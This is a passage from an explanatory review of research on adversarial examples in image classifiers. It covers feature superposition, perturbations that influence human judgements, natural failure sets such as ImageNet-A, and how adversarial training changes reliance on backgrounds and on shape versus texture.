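The second part is interference. Suppose 401 features share 200 dimensions, and one of them, "cat", overlaps with each of the other 400 by 0.05. A natural image that contains five of the other features at full strength changes the reading for "cat" by at most 0.25. An attacker who changes all 400 by 0.02 each, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, changes it by 0.4.

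The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reports that small networks become easier to attack as they represent more features per dimension, but leaves open how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and, in the pair of networks they compared in detail, roughly halved the average interference between features.

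Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real ImageNet network, so they could test only whether superposition changes with robustness, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's output from a few features at a time, on ResNet-18s with different degrees of robustness. The reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that those networks have less superposition, and they know of no other explanation. One possible alternative is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their layers' outputs may vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

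In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which each input contains separate evidence for several classes. The true label is the class with the most total evidence, so it can always be computed. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, PGD found adversarial examples that closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Close agreement is expected here because the network is linear, so the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

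Two other results are more informative. First, when the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true label. Second, attacks transferred between networks far more often when the networks arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5 per cent when the inputs were unrelated to each other and each network learned its own arrangement, compared with 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

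The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues forced vision transformers to pass everything through a narrow layer just before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects, such as pushing up "ship" and pushing down "horse" while turning a truck into a car. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but fell to 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, a form of regularisation, restored much of the effect without a narrow layer. But the network with a two-dimensional layer was only 59 per cent accurate on clean images. In more ordinary networks, interference at the last layer seems to explain little, and earlier layers may matter more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

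Adversarial examples caused by superposition are not clearly bugs or features. Each feature the attacker changes may be real and useful for something, but it affects the "cat" score because the network stores features in overlapping directions, and that effect needn't reflect anything about cats. Such an error wouldn't be a shortcut in the stronger sense, since no pattern that predicts "cat" causes it. It could still transfer to other networks, and Gorton and Lewis argue that it could also produce the relabelling result, because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features. If they are right, transfer and learnability are weaker evidence for non-robust features than both sides of the earlier exchange assumed. Natural images rarely activate features in such combinations, so these perturbations would normally move an image off the image manifold.

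### Perturbations that sway people

If the patterns were quirks of one kind of network, they should not affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Pixel values could change by up to 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is visible but doesn't stop anyone with time to look from recognising the animal.

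Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbations influenced people's answers. As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. A consistent preference for "dog" would show that the perturbation steered their choice rather than just making the picture harder to recognise.

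Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that in an experiment of this design the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Even with unlimited time, people made somewhat more mistakes on the perturbed cats and dogs (13.5 against 8.9 per cent). They saw this as a weakness of the experiment, because large perturbations may partly work by covering up important details.

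They therefore ran new experiments with budgets of 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. People's answers for the same pair depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less distorted copy. Even at 2 steps, their choices agreed with the perturbation more often than chance, but the effect was very small (52 per cent of choices, where chance is 50). For a network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations, the figure was 85.3 per cent.

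Earlier work gives some reason for caution. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to synthetic pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those data and found that when people chose among 48 labels, they agreed with the machine on only about 10 per cent of the images (chance is 2 per cent). In a new experiment with four labels, agreement was 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random but 28.5 per cent, close to chance, when all four named things with the picture's obvious colours or shapes. People seemed to be making educated guesses. However, most of these images were synthetic patterns rather than slightly altered photographs. The omelette experiment is also less open to this objection because it used the same two pictures for both questions.

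So the patterns in at least some perturbations aren't meaningless. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the agreement to subtle statistics of natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. They also found that people preferred perturbations from transformers to those from convolutional networks, and that the transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely. That fits Springer and colleagues' view that the faint patterns are often small pieces of visible ones. A person looking at a cat gives such pieces very little weight compared with the whole animal, but they may determine a classifier's answer.

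None of this applies to bugs, though, because both teams made their perturbations against several networks at once. That method favours patterns the networks share and filters out whatever is peculiar to one of them. There is no reason to expect Nakkiran's perturbations to influence people, since they don't fool even a separately trained copy of the same network.

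## Does the shortcut explanation predict how classifiers behave on natural images?

If the shortcut explanation is right, a standard classifier should get some unaltered photographs wrong because of non-robust features, and one that doesn't use those features should get the same photographs right. A non-robust feature agrees with the label only on average, so it must point to the wrong class on some photographs. In the earlier example with eleven measurements, each faint measurement does this in about 2 per cent of natural draws.

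A bolder prediction is that adversarial training, which suppresses non-robust features, should also reduce other shortcuts, such as reliance on backgrounds. That follows only if the shortcuts share a cause that adversarial training removes. But adversarial training penalises only patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and a small perturbation can't reverse a background such as a field of grass.

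Some evidence suggests that fine detail misleads classifiers on ordinary photographs, but it lacks an important control. The evidence counts against the bolder prediction that adversarial training makes networks rely less on shortcuts, because some kinds of adversarial training make them rely more on backgrounds.

### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

*Natural Jammers* compares pairs of networks on the 50,000 unaltered photographs of the ImageNet validation set. The networks in each pair have the same architecture, but one had standard training and the other adversarial training. The paper calls a photograph "jammed" if only the adversarially trained network labels it correctly. It attributes the standard network's error to a misleading non-robust feature, the "natural jammer". The comparison covers 17 adversarially trained networks, with L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3 or L∞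 budgets of 1 or 4 pixel steps.

| Architecture | Accuracy with standard training | Only the robust network right | Only the standard network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 3.7–5.3% | 9.6–21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 3.6–4.6% | 7.6–16.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 78.5% | 3.8–4.5% | 7.8–15.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 81.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 75.9% | 3.7% | 13.0% |

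The researchers looked most closely at two ResNet-50s, one standard and one trained for robustness with an L2 budget of 1. The robust network correctly classified 2,140 photographs that the standard network got wrong, or 18 per cent of the standard network's errors. On another 5,002 photographs, only the standard network was right. If non-robust features account for both groups, they helped more than twice as often as they hurt, which would explain why standard training favours them.

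But any two different networks will each get some photographs right that the other gets wrong. The obvious control is to compare two standard networks trained from different starting weights. If nearly as many photographs were "jammed", non-robust features would explain few of them. *Natural Jammers* reports no such comparison. The results for different budgets don't clearly support the explanation either. A larger budget should make a network ignore more non-robust features and so expose more jammed photographs, but for ResNet-18 the number fell from 2,639 at an L2 budget of 0.5 to 1,924 at 3. Networks trained with larger budgets are less accurate overall, which could hide the expected increase.

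The researchers also tested whether fine detail causes the errors. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard ResNet-50 labelled 31.8 per cent of the jammed photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 85.1 per cent on photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy to 23.7 per cent on the photographs that only it had labelled correctly. So fine detail contributes to both its errors and its successes. The contrast is partly automatic, though, because accuracy on the jammed photographs starts at zero and can only rise. The milder filter also corrected only about 680 jammed photographs, while it caused errors on about 4,900 that both networks had labelled correctly.

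Very small changes had a similar effect. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges and resizing the picture removed 738 photographs from the jammed group and added 873. The researchers conclude that small changes redistribute the errors without eliminating them. A simpler reading is that many jammed photographs lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any change can alter the network's answer. The standard network's average confidence in its wrong answers on these photographs was only 52 per cent.

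In the most direct test, they combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse content of one that both networks had labelled correctly. If the detail contained a cue for the wrong class, the standard network should often have given the hybrid that class. It did so 0.17 per cent of the time, little more than the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1000 classes. They infer that the detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the larger shapes in its own photograph. This is plausible, since fur texture may have little effect unless it lies on something shaped like an animal. But the coarse content of the second photograph was usually enough on its own to produce the right answer, so it could have outweighed a real but weak cue in the detail.

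Grass can mislead a classifier about any cow that isn't standing on it and any other animal that is. The jammers don't behave like that, and they also differ between architectures. The overlap between two jammed groups (the number of photographs in both divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.15, so groups of equal size shared at most about a quarter of their photographs. If the jammers were patterns that all networks learn from the same data, the overlap should be larger. Much of the jamming may be specific to each network, like the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found.

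### Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues searched for photographs that classifiers get badly wrong and collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. Nobody altered these photographs, so they aren't adversarial examples as defined here, despite the paper's title.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if the networks got any crop right or if either gave the correct class a probability above 15 per cent. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear, valid photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they cut 81,413 photographs to a shortlist of 1,452 and chose 80.

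They say that they could have chosen hundreds more dragonflies, so at least a few in every thousand downloaded photographs were suitable. A random sample of 50,000 would contain well over a hundred. Failures like these are common enough that anyone who tests a classifier on enough photographs from the same websites will find them. Training on those photographs could also correct the failures, because they would count towards the average loss. Neither is true of typical adversarial perturbations, because no realistic collection of ordinary photographs would include them.

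After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the networks relied too heavily on colour, texture and background. One network labelled a black and white dragonfly a skunk, and another labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94 per cent confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin. Networks also associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A person can see and name these shortcuts, but Hendrycks and colleagues inferred them from looking at the pictures and didn't vary each cue separately.

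Some failures are also sensitive to small changes. Across frames of a swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These changes are natural, like the small camera movements that Madan and colleagues searched through with CMA-Search.

If non-robust features were the main cause of these failures, adversarial training should have helped a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet, with perturbation budgets of up to 8/255. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 1.31 to 2.69 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes fell from 89.2 to 81.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead gave 2.13 per cent on ImageNet-A, so more than half of the small gain didn't require an attack. Larger networks did better, and a ResNeXt-101 reached 7.3 per cent. All these scores are from 2019 and don't show how well current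 classifiers do on ImageNet-A.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training reduces reliance on visible shortcuts. They compared standard ImageNet networks with 20 adversarially trained ones: a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five L2 and five L∞ perturbation budgets.

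One of their tests used ImageNet-9, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a network depends on a background that fits the object. The relative drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds was 9.7 per cent for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5.

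In absolute terms, nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger gap than the corresponding standard network, but only five of the ten L∞-trained ones did. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95 per cent of the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart. When the background didn't match the bird, accuracy fell more in all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones than in the standard network. On both datasets, the gaps mostly grew with the size of the perturbations allowed in training.

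They also added noise to either the object or the rest of the picture, to see which mattered more for accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, adversarial training with either kind of budget made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the rest of the picture. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1000 ImageNet classes, only L2 training had this effect.

The remaining test used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs, they lost about as much as expected. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, since the corruptions leave the usual background in place. But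 ObjectNet also changes how the object itself looks, so the result could also arise if these networks are worse at recognizing objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. The images with pasted backgrounds are better evidence because the background changes while the object stays the same.

Together, the tests are good evidence that L2 adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. The evidence is much weaker for L∞ training, the kind the main ImageNet leaderboard measures. But even for L∞ training, the results don't show the general reduction in shortcuts that the bolder prediction requires.

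### How suppressing faint patterns can strengthen visible ones

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that predicts a number from some intended features and some incidental ones correlated with them. They prove that the average squared error under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖ is the most that an attacker can change the prediction. Under an L2 budget, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. Under an L∞ budget, it is the sum of their absolute values.

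Suppose three incidental features always agree with one intended feature. A rule can put a weight of 1 on the intended feature, or a weight of ¼ on each of the four. Both rules make the same predictions on natural data. The Euclidean length of the weights is 1 for the first rule and ½ for the second, so an L2 attacker does half as much damage to the second rule, and adversarial training leads to that rule. The sum of the weights is 1 for both, so the second rule has no advantage against an L∞ attacker. It regains the advantage if the incidental features vary over a wider range than the intended one, because smaller weights on them then have the same effect on the output. A change of background from forest to open sea, for instance, is far larger than any commonly used attack budget.

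Adversarial training can also make a visible shortcut more influential without increasing its weight, by weakening the faint evidence that used to outweigh it. In the eleven-measurement example, the strong measurement contributed 18 units of log-odds and the ten faint ones contributed 80. Suppose that 12 of the 18 units come from the background and 6 from the object's outline. If an object of class A appears against a background typical of class B, the background counts against A, and the total is 6 − 12 + 80 = 74. The classifier still classifies the object as A. Adversarial training reduces the contribution of the faint measurements from 80 to about 3 and hardly changes the others. The total is now about 6 − 12 + 3 = −3, so the classifier classifies the object as B.

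In this example the faint patterns belong to the object and remain reliable when the background changes. If they were as unreliable as the background, removing them would not lower accuracy on photographs with changed backgrounds. The background results are therefore some evidence that adversarial training removes some useful information about the object, as we would expect from Springer and colleagues' idea of small pieces of visible features.

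### Shape and texture

Researchers have generally found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture than standard networks do. This seems to support the bolder prediction, since texture is a well-known shortcut. The finding also makes sense because changing each pixel by a few intensity levels can disturb a faint texture but can't move an animal's outline.

The usual test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). It uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make images with conflicting cues, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The score is

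shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Standard convolutional networks mostly chose the texture, and people mostly chose the shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that vision transformers have a weaker texture bias than convolutional networks. The measure of shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue, so a network can have a high shape bias while labelling few of the images correctly by shape.

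Later work casts doubt on how well the test separates the two cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples where the texture cue is really a shape. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), researchers faded the textured background of the test images towards white, and a ResNet-50's preference for texture fell in proportion. The score therefore depends on the strength of each cue in the test images as well as on the network. A network that becomes less sensitive to fine detail could get a higher shape score without getting any better at recognising shapes.

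Even if the shift towards shape is real, the network could also rely more on backgrounds. The test sets an object's shape against a texture and doesn't measure whether the network uses the surroundings. Trees and horizons have shapes too, and they survive small perturbations as well as a bird's outline does. Reducing texture bias also doesn't necessarily prevent failures on natural images. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 entirely on images with artificial textures, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.31 to 2.09 per cent.

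### How robust are current classifiers?

The main leaderboard for adversarially trained classifiers is RobustBench. Its best ImageNet entry is a modified Swin-L, a large transformer. Bunzel lists its accuracy as 78.8 per cent on clean images and 62.1 per cent under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Reznik and colleagues tested an unmodified Swin-L, which scored 62.3 per cent, but they used only 1,000 images, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0 per cent for a standard ResNet-50.

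The leading figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from a network modified with MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same modification scores 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists 73.1 per cent under another attack. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so it isn't a good guide to what the largest recent systems could achieve.

CLIP, an influential early vision-language model, is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Like other vision-language models, it learns from images paired with text instead of a fixed list of classes, which might be expected to discourage shortcuts specific to ImageNet. It classifies an image by scoring how well it matches descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against such a description, and random noise about 0.25. When Salvatore and colleagues ran their search from noise on CLIP,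 they required a score of 0.6, twice that of a typical photograph, and the results still looked like noise. CLIP therefore confidently matches text to meaningless images, although this experiment doesn't measure how small a perturbation of a photograph would fool it. Many later vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder or a similar one, so they may have the same weakness.

A network that resists small perturbations can still disagree with people about other images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made to target it. The average across the networks had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one network in each pair could match a person's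 choice, but one network could have agreed with people much more often than the others, and none did.

The better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these 17, the networks that were more robust to PGD didn't agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and these pictures were farther away.

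The best ImageNet networks still lose about 17 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Some of that loss may come from non-robust features that training failed to suppress, and some from faults specific to individual networks, which Crawford and colleagues found even after adversarial training. The loss therefore doesn't measure how much the networks rely on shortcuts. The correlation between robustness and the size of a network's class regions doesn't separate these causes either.

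A network can even become more robust by using a shortcut. Moayeri and colleagues added a slight tint to CIFAR-10 images, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five, and trained ResNet-18s on them. The tint had nothing to do with the objects, but the more reliably it predicted the group of classes, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.
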